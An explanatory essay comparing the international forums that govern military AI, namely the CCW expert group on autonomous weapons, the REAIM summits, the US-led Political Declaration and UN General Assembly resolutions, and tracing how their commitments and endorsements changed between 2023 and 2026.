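# Fragmented governance of military AI: the REAIM summits, the US-led Political Declaration, the CCW and the UN General Assembly

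## Which forums deal with military AI, and how do they differ?

Governments have been trying since the mid-2010s to agree on how armed forces may use artificial intelligence (AI), and they now do so in several forums at once. A group of experts meets in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons. Officials, companies and researchers attend a series of summits that the Netherlands began in 2023, held in a different city each time. The United States drafted its own declaration and invited other states to join it. The United Nations General Assembly votes every autumn on resolutions about much the same subjects. None of these efforts has yet produced a binding rule written for military AI. The existing law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, applies to new weapons as well as old ones, but states disagree about whether it needs additions. There are also other forums. Sweijs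 and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, counted at least seven international initiatives on military AI alone, and more have started since.

### Autonomous weapons and the wider field

The topics each forum may discuss depend on the distinction between two terms. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. *AI in the military domain* is the UN's phrase for all military uses of AI, from logistics and intelligence to targeting.

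The Geneva experts have argued for years over the first of these. Their December 2025 working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person sets the target parameters beforehand or, despite the word "lethal", if it only destroys objects. The drafters also left room to exclude certain types of system later.

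A weapon can come close to the experts' characterisation of LAWS without using AI. The Goalkeeper, a gun on Dutch navy ships, targets incoming missiles and operates largely by itself, but it runs on an optimisation algorithm that is not AI, as Afina and Mannsperger explain in *Benchmark I*, a conference report from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The Dutch defence ministry finds this simpler method more reliable for that job.

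A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that analyses data and suggests targets or actions to an officer, who makes the decision. It may well use AI, and it may influence who is killed, but it falls outside LAWS because a person chooses to attack. As Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) note in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, not all military AI is LAWS, and not all LAWS involve AI. A forum with a mandate for LAWS can therefore take up the Goalkeeper but not the targeting software, while a forum on military AI can take up the software but not the Goalkeeper.

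### The expert group on autonomous weapons

The oldest of the four processes belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Autonomous weapons are discussed there because the treaty's parties can add a protocol, a separate binding agreement, when a new kind of weapon worries them, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995. They began discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) at informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At their review conference in late 2016, they set up a standing body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), to build on those meetings. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the group has met every year since.

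The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is open to all 128 parties to the convention, whose delegations negotiate the text, although its name suggests a small panel of specialists. Observers may attend but have no say in the outcome. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, lists them as states outside the convention, international organisations and civil society groups.

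The GGE works by consensus, meaning it adopts a text only if no party objects. Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that any single country can therefore stop an agreement, and that whatever survives is likely to sit at a low common denominator. When the group finished its latest text in September 2026, The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to it. That number is misleading because it is the convention's whole membership, and consensus means only that none of those countries blocked the text, not that they all support it.

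Such a text takes a lot of work. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that month that the group had spent thirty days in formal session between 2024 and 2026, with many informal consultations in between, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

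The GGE's reports are not legally binding, and neither are its eleven guiding principles from 2019. The group makes recommendations to the CCW's parties, which may decide to negotiate a protocol, but a protocol would bind only the states that accept it. For the 2024–2026 round, the parties asked for "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same document. In November 2026 the parties extended the talks for two years, again without committing themselves to binding rules.

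### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands launched REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The CCW's parties had set up the GGE more than six years earlier. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, a July 2026 overview of all these processes, the Dutch wanted to widen the discussion beyond LAWS, bring in people from outside government, and give states fresh momentum in setting norms.

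The first summit, in The Hague, had little in common with a treaty negotiation. Javadi and Onderco (2024), in *What does global military AI governance need?*, describe 2,000 attendees from a hundred countries, some thirty-five breakout sessions, twenty AI demonstrations, an academic forum and a student hub. The summit also led to a Global Commission of experts to write recommendations. Seoul hosted the second summit in September 2024, and A Coruña, in Spain, hosted the third on 4–5 February 2026. Some observers expected the third to be the last, but Kenya has since announced a fourth for Nairobi in April 2027. Between summits the organisers hold regional consultations, five in 2024 and five more in 2025, so that governments far from the host city can shape the agenda.

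In principle, any state may attend the REAIM summits except Russia, which the organisers did not invite because of its invasion of Ukraine. The first summit may have been more restrictive, since Javadi and Onderco report that Iran also complained of being excluded from it.

Each REAIM summit ends with an outcome document, and each government present decides whether to endorse it. There is no vote, and no state can block others from endorsing. This makes agreement much easier to reach than in the GGE, but an endorsement creates no legal duty. In The Hague, 57 states, including China, endorsed the Call to Action. Each list of endorsers is tied to its summit, so states that change their minds a year later must wait for the next document.

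REAIM has the broadest scope of the forums. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises the 2025 consultations, where participants worked through a fictional scenario about buying and using three kinds of system: AI for electronic warfare, swarms of uncrewed craft for surveillance, and decision-support software. The GGE could discuss these systems only if they also selected and attacked targets by themselves. The Latin American consultation also covered policing, border security and organised crime, because those are the region's main security concerns.

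### The Political Declaration

On the last day of the Hague summit, the United States announced its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Javadi and Onderco think this probably surprised the Dutch organisers. They read it as an attempt to build a coalition around the American view of military AI, outside the UN and with China in mind. This motive is their inference, and their essay argues that REAIM is the better option.

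Only states can join the Declaration, and they can do so at any time. The United States wrote the text, amended it in November 2023, and spent that autumn briefing other governments to win their support, without negotiating in the ordinary sense. States that endorse the Declaration accept ten legally non-binding measures of good practice. They then meet in three working groups, on assurance (testing that a system does what it should), accountability and oversight. Since its title names both AI and autonomy, the Declaration covers both the decision-support system and the Goalkeeper.

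By January 2024, 51 states had joined the Political Declaration. Afina and Persi Paoli gave the number as "over 50" in May 2025, which doesn't show whether more had joined since. Every EU member state endorsed it, including Austria and Ireland, the two that had declined to endorse REAIM's Call to Action in The Hague, so the declaration's membership is not simply a subset of REAIM's.

The Declaration's current status is unclear. Just Security reports that the United States has suspended its work on the Declaration, despite considerable support among like-minded states. The report gives no date or reason, and does not suggest that any state has withdrawn its endorsement. But a voluntary text depends heavily on a government to recruit new members and call meetings, and the United States filled that role.

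### The General Assembly

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, votes on draft resolutions each autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes on them again in December. A majority is enough to adopt a resolution, so no state can block one alone.

A resolution adopted by a majority of the General Assembly is a recommendation, and does not bind even the states that voted for it. In December 2025, the Assembly "demanded" human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. According to a United Nations press release, 118 states voted in favour and nine voted against, including France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Those four governments acquired no new obligation. The Assembly's practical power is to commission reports, convene meetings and open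 negotiations on a treaty, which would bind the states that join it.

On military AI, the Assembly has two main lines of resolutions, with different sponsors and different subjects.

Austria leads the General Assembly's resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which began with resolution 78/241 in December 2023 and continued with 79/62 a year later. Austria put forward a third in 2025 with thirty co-sponsors, according to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete their work on the elements of an instrument, but did not create a process of its own. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* indicates that the series continued in 2026.

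The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, sponsor the other line of General Assembly resolutions. Resolution 79/239 of December 2024 was the Assembly's first on AI in the military domain. Afina and Mannsperger call its scope a landmark because it extends past LAWS to command and control, decision support, intelligence, logistics, training and cyber operations. The resolution asked governments, companies and researchers for their views by April 2025, and the Secretary-General reported on them that June. In December 2025, resolution 80/58 ordered informal exchanges among states, which took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. A third text followed in 2026, but no resolution in this line has yet created a permanent body.

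| Process | Who takes part | Decision rule | Legal force | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGE on LAWS (since 2016) | 128 CCW parties; others observe | Consensus | Reports do not bind; a protocol would bind states that accept it | LAWS |
| REAIM (since 2023) | States except Russia; companies, researchers, civil society | Each state endorses or abstains | None | AI in the military domain |
| Political Declaration (2023) | States only | Each state endorses or abstains | None | Military AI and autonomy |
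| General Assembly, Austrian line (since 2023) | 193 UN members | Majority vote | Recommendation | LAWS |
| General Assembly, Dutch-Korean line (since 2024) | 193 UN members | Majority vote | Recommendation | AI in the military domain |

### Overlap without a hierarchy

International relations scholars call this kind of arrangement a *regime complex*, meaning a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with no hierarchy among them. Because there is no hierarchy, the First Committee has no say over the future of the GGE, for example. In 2026 it met in October, a month before the CCW's parties were to decide that future. According to Just Security, governments that wanted a new UN process could launch one in October and risk interfering with the GGE, or wait until November and risk losing time and momentum.

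The forums share backers and are not rival camps. The Netherlands founded REAIM, chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026 and co-sponsors one of the General Assembly's two lines of resolutions. In its 2025 First Committee statement, *UNGA 1C80*, it promised to carry that resolution forward with South Korea. Much of the growth in forums comes from governments that want more rules and start a new forum when an existing one is slow. UN institutions do the same. In October 2026 UNIDIR announced another forum on military AI, for "actors from every relevant sector", according to ABC News's *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). ABC News called it the first international forum of its kind, although REAIM had been bringing governments and companies together for more than three years.

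This overlap also permits *forum shopping*, in which a state chooses the institution most likely to give the result it wants. Differing decision rules give states a reason to do this. A government that fears new restrictions is safest in the CCW, where it has a veto. One that wants a text quickly, and doesn't need the objectors' support, will do better in the Assembly or at a summit.

Critics make three arguments against dividing the governance of military AI among several forums. First, they argue that it weakens commitments, because a state can get credit for endorsing a mild text in one forum while a stricter one stalls in another. Second, they suspect that militarily strong states use the choice of forums to end up in whichever binds them least. Third, they point to gaps, because some systems fall between the forums' mandates and some powers stay away from forums where others accept restraint.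 These problems count against fragmentation only if the number of forums helped to cause them, and a government that does not want to be bound might behave the same way in a single forum.

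## Have commitments become weaker as the forums multiplied?

If states make weaker promises when they spread them over several forums, later texts should be vaguer than earlier ones. Governments produced five documents between February 2023 and February 2026 that allow a comparison. Three came from the REAIM summits: the *Call to Action* (2023) in The Hague, the *Blueprint for Action* (2024) in Seoul, and the *Pathways to Action* (2026) in A Coruña. The other two are versions of the US-led Political Declaration. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reprinted the guidelines from the first version, issued in February 2023. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduced the second version, from that November, with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser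 on autonomous weapons, helped to develop the declaration.

None of the five texts is legally binding, so they differ mainly in how precisely they describe a duty and how firmly states accept it. States that endorse the Political Declaration say they "will" implement its measures. In the REAIM texts, states mostly "invite" governments, companies and others to act, which is looser wording whatever the action. Three subjects come up often enough to trace from one text to the next.

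| Text | Human responsibility and control | Testing and legal review | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, February 2023 | Humans stay responsible; human oversight | Warning about too little testing; no legal review | Nothing |
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Rigorous testing; "effective steps, such as legal reviews" | Human control |
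| Political Declaration, November 2023 | "Appropriate care"; training against over-trust in machines | Rigorous testing; "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" | Nothing |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Responsibility never passes to machines; human control over the use of force | More talks on testing; encouragement of legal review | Human control |
| Pathways to Action, February 2026 | States and individuals accountable; human judgement in decision support | Testing built into doctrine and procurement; "conduct legal reviews" | Nothing |

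### Human responsibility and control

In The Hague, governments promised to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions made with military AI, but did not describe what a responsible person would have to do. In Seoul they went further, agreeing that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and that human involvement includes judgement and control over the use of force.

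The A Coruña text, REAIM's third document, is more detailed about responsibility but less demanding about control. It covers omissions as well as actions, calls for clear chains of command, and suggests digital forensics and after-action reviews so investigators can find out who did what. Decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement. But the text omits the Seoul phrase about control over the use of force, and the degree of human involvement now depends on the operational context, the system's function and several other factors. An army could satisfy the new wording even if nobody had much control over an attack, as long as it kept good records.

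The Political Declaration changed less. Its first version called for personnel to exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment", and the drafters cut the reference to human judgment from the second. But they added a warning about automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking.

### Testing and legal review

The Hague text has the weakest wording on testing. Its endorsers said that adopting AI too slowly could put an army at a disadvantage and that adopting it without enough testing could cause unintended harm. They proposed to exchange lessons but did not mention legal reviews, in which a government checks whether it could use a new weapon lawfully.

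On the last day of the same summit, the United States published much more specific guidelines. States should test military AI rigorously throughout its life and take "effective steps, such as legal reviews" to keep its use lawful. In November, the United States revised the text, changing "effective" to "appropriate" and loosening the guideline on shutting systems down. The February version called for states to design military AI so that they could deactivate it if it behaved in unintended ways, but the revision made deactivation one example of an appropriate safeguard.

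Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, compares the two versions more favourably. He points out that design methods now have to be transparent to defence personnel as well as auditable, and that states should take "proactive" and not merely "deliberate" steps against bias. Apart from one large omission, on nuclear weapons, he considers the changes improvements or exceedingly minor. The change to the shutdown guideline seems to me to be neither. The revision also moved the promise to keep discussing these practices to a list of commitments at the end and removed its reference to exports of military AI, although Depp writes that the promise itself was dropped.

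Within REAIM, the language on legal review and testing became steadily firmer. RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, considered the Seoul text an advance on the one from The Hague and highlighted its encouragement of legal reviews. On testing, governments in Seoul committed only to more discussion. In A Coruña they called for testing requirements in doctrine and procurement, certification of some systems, and audit trails with incident reporting. They also plainly instructed states to conduct legal reviews, rather than encouraging them to do so.

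### The nuclear clause

The clause on human control over nuclear weapons has been added and then dropped twice. It first appeared in the February 2023 version of the Political Declaration, which said states should maintain "human control and involvement" in every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The November version omitted it.

Depp attributes the removal of the clause to the other signatories, many of which were reluctant to agree to constraints on nuclear weapons because they thought this would legitimise the weapons. So the clause was not dropped to protect a nuclear power's freedom of action. The United States had already adopted the principle in its 2022 nuclear policy and in a joint statement with France and the United Kingdom.

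In September 2024 the clause reappeared in Seoul, almost word for word, with an added reference to "the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which addresses the objection that Depp describes. It had been dropped from the Political Declaration less than a year earlier, and would not have been revived if the Declaration had been the only forum.

The Seoul sentence on human control of nuclear decisions disappeared again in A Coruña. REAIM's own Global Commission had recommended a binding agreement on the subject in September 2025. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that governments took up two of the Commission's five core recommendations and left out this one, along with a permanent dialogue mechanism and a central network of experts. RSIS finds the nuclear omission unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their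 arsenals. That would explain why they resisted a binding agreement, but it explains less well why the Seoul sentence was dropped, since it was non-binding and close to what three nuclear-armed states had already declared.

### More detail, fewer endorsements

The REAIM texts did not become steadily weaker overall. They gained detail on testing, legal review and accountability, but dropped language on human control over the use of force and over nuclear weapons. There was a much clearer decline in the number of governments willing to endorse them.

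The 57 governments that endorsed the Hague text included every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse it. The number of endorsements rose to 61 in Seoul, according to South Korea's Foreign Ministry. In A Coruña, 85 states attended but only 35 endorsed the document on the day, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn. The number had reached 40 by late February 2026, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now has 45.

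The earlier totals are from the summits themselves, so 35 is the fairer comparison, but even 45 is well below 57. The 45 endorsers include France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, all nuclear-armed. They also include Austria and Ireland, which had declined to endorse the Hague text, so some governments were moving towards REAIM while others left.

China and the United States both endorsed the Hague text, although the Reuters report in Dawn gives the impression that China did not. Only the United States endorsed the Seoul text, and neither country endorsed the one from A Coruña.

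The Political Declaration, by contrast, gained endorsers after American diplomats softened several clauses. No other government publicly endorsed the February 2023 version. The revised version had 32 endorsing states by 1 November and 47 three weeks later (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). According to a later Fox News report, the United States and 54 partners had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. REAIM's hosts lost about two fifths of their Seoul endorsers when they produced a more concrete text. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the A Coruña process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones.

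### Geneva, September 2026

The expert group on autonomous weapons (the GGE), by contrast, could not adopt a text and let unwilling states stay out. Its instructions from 2023 were to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The Dutch chair developed these elements in a rolling text, revised from session to session.

Many delegations thought the draft was good enough to begin treaty negotiations. Brazil said so on behalf of 42 countries in September 2025, and a year later the number of supporters had passed 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project linked to the campaign for a treaty.

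The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Three weeks later, the Washington Post described the last day of drafting, relying on documents and three people familiar with the talks. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays the newspaper's account. In a closed session of roughly fifteen hours, American and Russian diplomats reportedly had several safeguards removed, including requirements that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users take ethical considerations into account, and that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike. Each of the two governments had about ten lawyers there, nearly twice the size of other delegations, and the smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

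Some of the deleted language resembled the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, according to a digest of the Post's report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026). In June 2026 President Trump had ordered an update of that directive within 90 days, and by late September the government had not published a new version. American diplomats may have wanted to keep these limits out of an international text because their own government was reconsidering them, though this is an inference from the timing.

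The Dutch government nevertheless welcomed the report as a significant breakthrough. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) adds that diplomats and arms control experts saw it as the most substantial progress in more than a decade of talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) complained that the report did not reflect all the progress the group had made, but still called it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, has the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?", a fair question about a text adopted this way.

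### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The next decision was up to the CCW's parties, who met for their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in the week of 16 November. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, which may bias Løvold's commentary, but the successive wordings he records are specific. Russia began the week by blocking the agenda. A clear majority still supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states were ready to do so in one year.

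By Thursday evening, delegates had put the operative parts of that proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" was now an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol". Another heavily qualified sentence suggested that the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

On Friday afternoon, 20 November, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Delegates did not seem to know what this meant, since the CCW is itself a framework to which parties attach protocols. Overnight, the wording went back to a plain "protocol". Delegates then settled for an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions. They at first presumed that it would still be a protocol, but later dropped that presumption.

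At about two in the morning, the draft on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with no requirement any longer that the instrument be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The parties adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", left the instrument's legal force undecided, and gave themselves until 2028.

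In his headline, Løvold blames Russia and the United States equally. But in his account of the last hours, he attributes the decisive objections to Russia, and says in more general terms that the United States gradually weakened the text earlier in the week.

The result falls far short of the binding protocol that most delegations had wanted on Tuesday. In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres had called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to the American Journal of International Law note. But the group's old task was to formulate *elements* of an instrument, and its new task is to produce the instrument itself. The Associated Press reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding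 rules, said states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

### What weakened the texts?

Parallel forums, the consensus rule and worse relations between the major powers would each be expected to weaken texts, so we cannot tell from a weak text alone which of them caused it. The order of events and the differences between the forums are more useful evidence.

Campaigners objected to parallel forums from the start. In 2023 a Stop Killer Robots official called the Political Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. But the United States had opposed a binding agreement inside the GGE well before it wrote the Declaration. The GGE's results were also modest before REAIM or the Declaration could have had much effect on them, which the American Journal of International Law note attributed to years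 of deciding by consensus. In May 2023, for example, the group adopted neither the draft articles from the United States and six allies nor the stronger proposals from other states. It agreed only on non-binding conclusions about existing law.

REAIM's decline is better evidence for the critics, because it came after a rival forum, the General Assembly, took up military AI between the Seoul and A Coruña summits. Some observers think this drew support away from REAIM. RSIS calls that explanation misleading. REAIM's two founders also sponsored the Assembly's resolutions, to take the summits' ideas to more states.

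This shows what the sponsors intended, but other governments may still have seen less reason to endorse a summit text once the UN had taken up the subject. The behaviour of the two largest powers is stronger evidence. China declined to endorse the Seoul text three months before the Assembly's first resolution. The United States backed away from REAIM in 2026 but also suspended work on its own Political Declaration, which makes its retreat from REAIM hard to explain as a move to a more convenient forum for voluntary commitments.

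Worse relations between governments seem to explain the outcome at A Coruña better. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn agree in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, noting that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul. They argue that governments unsure of their standing with Washington are wary of endorsing principles that a great power might oppose. Afina's explanation, that the text had become too concrete for some governments, could also be true, and nobody has interviewed enough of the fifty abstaining governments to tell how much each explanation mattered.

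The United States and Russia are rivals, but they pushed in the same direction in Geneva, so bad relations do not explain what happened there. According to South Korea's East Asia Institute, quoted by 凤凰网, American scepticism about international oversight of AI combined with Russian distrust of Western-led norms. Their different reasons made little difference to the text.

Those objections had an effect because the Geneva talks required consensus. In A Coruña, the United States and China could stay out while the other governments kept their document. In Geneva, the majority needed Russia's agreement and repeatedly gave up wording to get it. Much the same reluctance led to fewer endorsements in A Coruña and a weaker text in Geneva. The Geneva text lost its safeguards in September and the promise of a binding protocol in November. Both changes happened within a single forum where all the main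 military powers were present.

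## Do states choose the forum that suits them, and what is left uncovered?

Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that powerful states gain from fragmented international law. When one institution becomes too responsive to weaker states, a powerful state can move the subject to another or create a new one. Narrow mandates also keep weaker states from trading support across subjects and building a lasting coalition, as they could in one broad negotiation, so they have to start again each time.

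A state that is forum shopping should accept in one forum roughly what it rejects in another, and the difference should depend more on the forum's rules or membership than on the wording of the text. Refusals in several forums do not prove forum shopping, because a government that rejected every limit on its military AI would have a similar record. A government that leaves one forum and does nothing in the others is refusing limits rather than forum shopping. Elections complicate the test, since a new government may disagree with the old one.

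| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM text, 2023 | Endorsed | Not invited | Endorsed |
| REAIM text, 2024 | Endorsed | Not invited | Did not endorse |
| REAIM text, 2026 | Did not endorse | Not invited | Did not endorse |
| Political Declaration | Wrote it, later suspended work | Did not join | Did not join |
| Assembly resolution on military AI, 2024 | For | Against | For |
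| Assembly resolution on military AI, 2025 | Against | Against | For |
| Assembly resolution on LAWS, 2025 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| UN exchanges on military AI, June 2026 | Absent | Attended | Attended |
| GGE on LAWS | Takes part | Takes part | Takes part |

### The United States

Until 2025 the United States accepted voluntary texts in almost any forum and opposed binding ones. It wrote the Political Declaration, endorsed two REAIM documents and, as RSIS notes, co-sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI. In the 2024 committee vote on that resolution, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, only Russia and North Korea voted against it.

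The Trump administration changed course in November 2025, when the United States voted against the next resolution on military AI. Its delegate said Washington would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). The delegate argued that the resolution could lead to a global regime with central control over a critical technology and over American forces, which would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation, and also objected to a reference to human rights law. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the vote with President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI.

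The United States then kept the subject out of another UN body. Many governments wanted the UN Disarmament Commission to agree in 2026 on recommendations about emerging technologies. All UN member states belong to the commission, which decides by consensus. Just Security reports that the United States opposed the agenda item, so the commission could meet only informally, to discuss its own working methods. In June the United States also stayed away from the Assembly's exchanges on military AI in Geneva.

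At the November 2025 meeting, the American delegate said that the United States welcomed talks with other nations outside the UN. The United States has left the UN discussions but has so far put little effort into an alternative, so this is not a clear case of forum shopping. It suspended work on its own Declaration, whose endorsers had held only one plenary meeting by January 2025, and it did not endorse the REAIM text from A Coruña. It may yet return to REAIM, which it has rejected less firmly than a UN role.

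American votes on other subjects suggest a broader dislike of UN disarmament texts. In the same session, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on environmental norms in arms control, and only the United States and Israel opposed one on preventing an arms race in outer space.

The GGE on autonomous weapons is the main exception, and its consensus rule is an obvious attraction. Just Security gives that rule as the reason many major military states want to keep those talks in the CCW. On the same morning that it rejected the military AI resolution, the United States joined a consensus in favour of a permanent UN mechanism on cyber security, which will also work by consensus. So it accepts some UN processes on sensitive technologies, but the veto that consensus provides is not always enough for it, since it would have had one in the Disarmament Commission too.

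The votes on nuclear weapons are better evidence that the venue matters. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that human beings, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, in a statement they drafted themselves. Yet all three voted against the General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, written by other states, which demanded human control over nuclear command systems. They may, however, have objected because the resolution also presented human control as a measure pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

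### Russia

Russia's position has changed less. It voted against the military AI resolutions in 2024 and 2025, and told the First Committee that the 2025 resolution promoted "an exclusively Western approach" based on the idea of responsible use. It said that criteria such as "human-centred" and "trustworthy" did not come from the law of armed conflict and that not every state had agreed to them. It also complained that the sponsors exaggerated the risks of AI, which it said could make weapons more effective and reduce errors, and it objected to the role the resolution gave to companies, academics and campaign groups.

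Some of these complaints have support beyond Russia's allies. Mexico voted for the resolution but abstained on some paragraphs, arguing that states had never agreed on what "responsible" meant and that the sponsors were deciding it for them. It also objected to the text recognising talks among small groups of like-minded countries. Iran, which abstained, called "responsible application" ambiguous and warned against a few countries monopolising the technology.

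Unlike the United States, Russia attended the June 2026 exchanges and submitted a working paper. It called REAIM "destructive" but said it could accept a dialogue on military AI that was inclusive, worked by consensus and involved all the big powers. However, Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that Russia was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures". It proposed moving the discussion to the Disarmament Commission, where the United States had just blocked the subject. Just Security calls this proposal perhaps mischievous, since Russia knew that Washington would probably oppose it.

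Russia accepts a divided vote when it has a majority. In November 2026 it took its own resolution on AI governance, which leaves out military uses, to the Assembly's Second Committee. The committee, which deals with economic questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United Kingdom noted that the text lacked consensus. Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador accused Western governments of trying to delay important decisions.

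Russia therefore chooses its procedure according to the result it wants. But it has not accepted in any other forum the limits on military AI that it rejects in the General Assembly. It refuses binding rules in every forum, and its procedural arguments help to delay such rules.

### China

China voted for the Assembly's resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. At the June 2026 exchanges, it supported a new UN process and accused the absent United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. China stated its preference for the UN in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which favours discussions there on an international institution for AI.

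This preference would explain why China votes for UN talks and did not endorse the last two REAIM texts, but not why it endorsed the first, in The Hague, or abstained on the Assembly's 2025 resolution on LAWS. China's choices are also consistent with a willingness to talk but not to accept specific limits. The Hague text was vague and the military AI resolutions mainly arranged further discussion, while the Seoul text had more on human control and the LAWS resolution was written with a view to treaty negotiations.

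China says publicly that it supports a binding instrument on LAWS, but Just Security expects it to be cautious about anything that would constrain its current military advantages. RSIS warned in January 2025 that China's failure to endorse the Seoul summit's outcome did not necessarily mean it opposed the initiative. China did not endorse the 2026 outcome either, which makes that reading less plausible but does not show whether it objected to the content, the membership or both.

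### Supporters of a treaty choose forums too

Austria took autonomous weapons to the General Assembly in 2023 because the GGE was moving slowly. RSIS describes the resulting resolution, and a conference in Vienna the following April, as ways to continue the discussion without the consensus rule. This is forum shopping by the same definition used for the great powers. Austria could also point to membership, since many UN members do not belong to the CCW. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin write in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that by 2025 the talks on autonomous weapons had "expanded from Geneva to New York".

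Russia was unimpressed by the May 2025 consultations in New York, saying that a limited number of states had repeated well-known positions.

Treaty supporters like the Assembly because a majority there can keep text that a few states oppose. In 2025 the United States, Russia, Iran and, for one of the texts, Israel requested votes on the resolutions on LAWS and military AI, or on parts of them. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists separate committee votes on 25 paragraphs. The majority kept every one, and none drew more than five votes against. In Geneva ten months later, by contrast, American and Russian diplomats reportedly had several safeguards removed from the GGE's text in one night.

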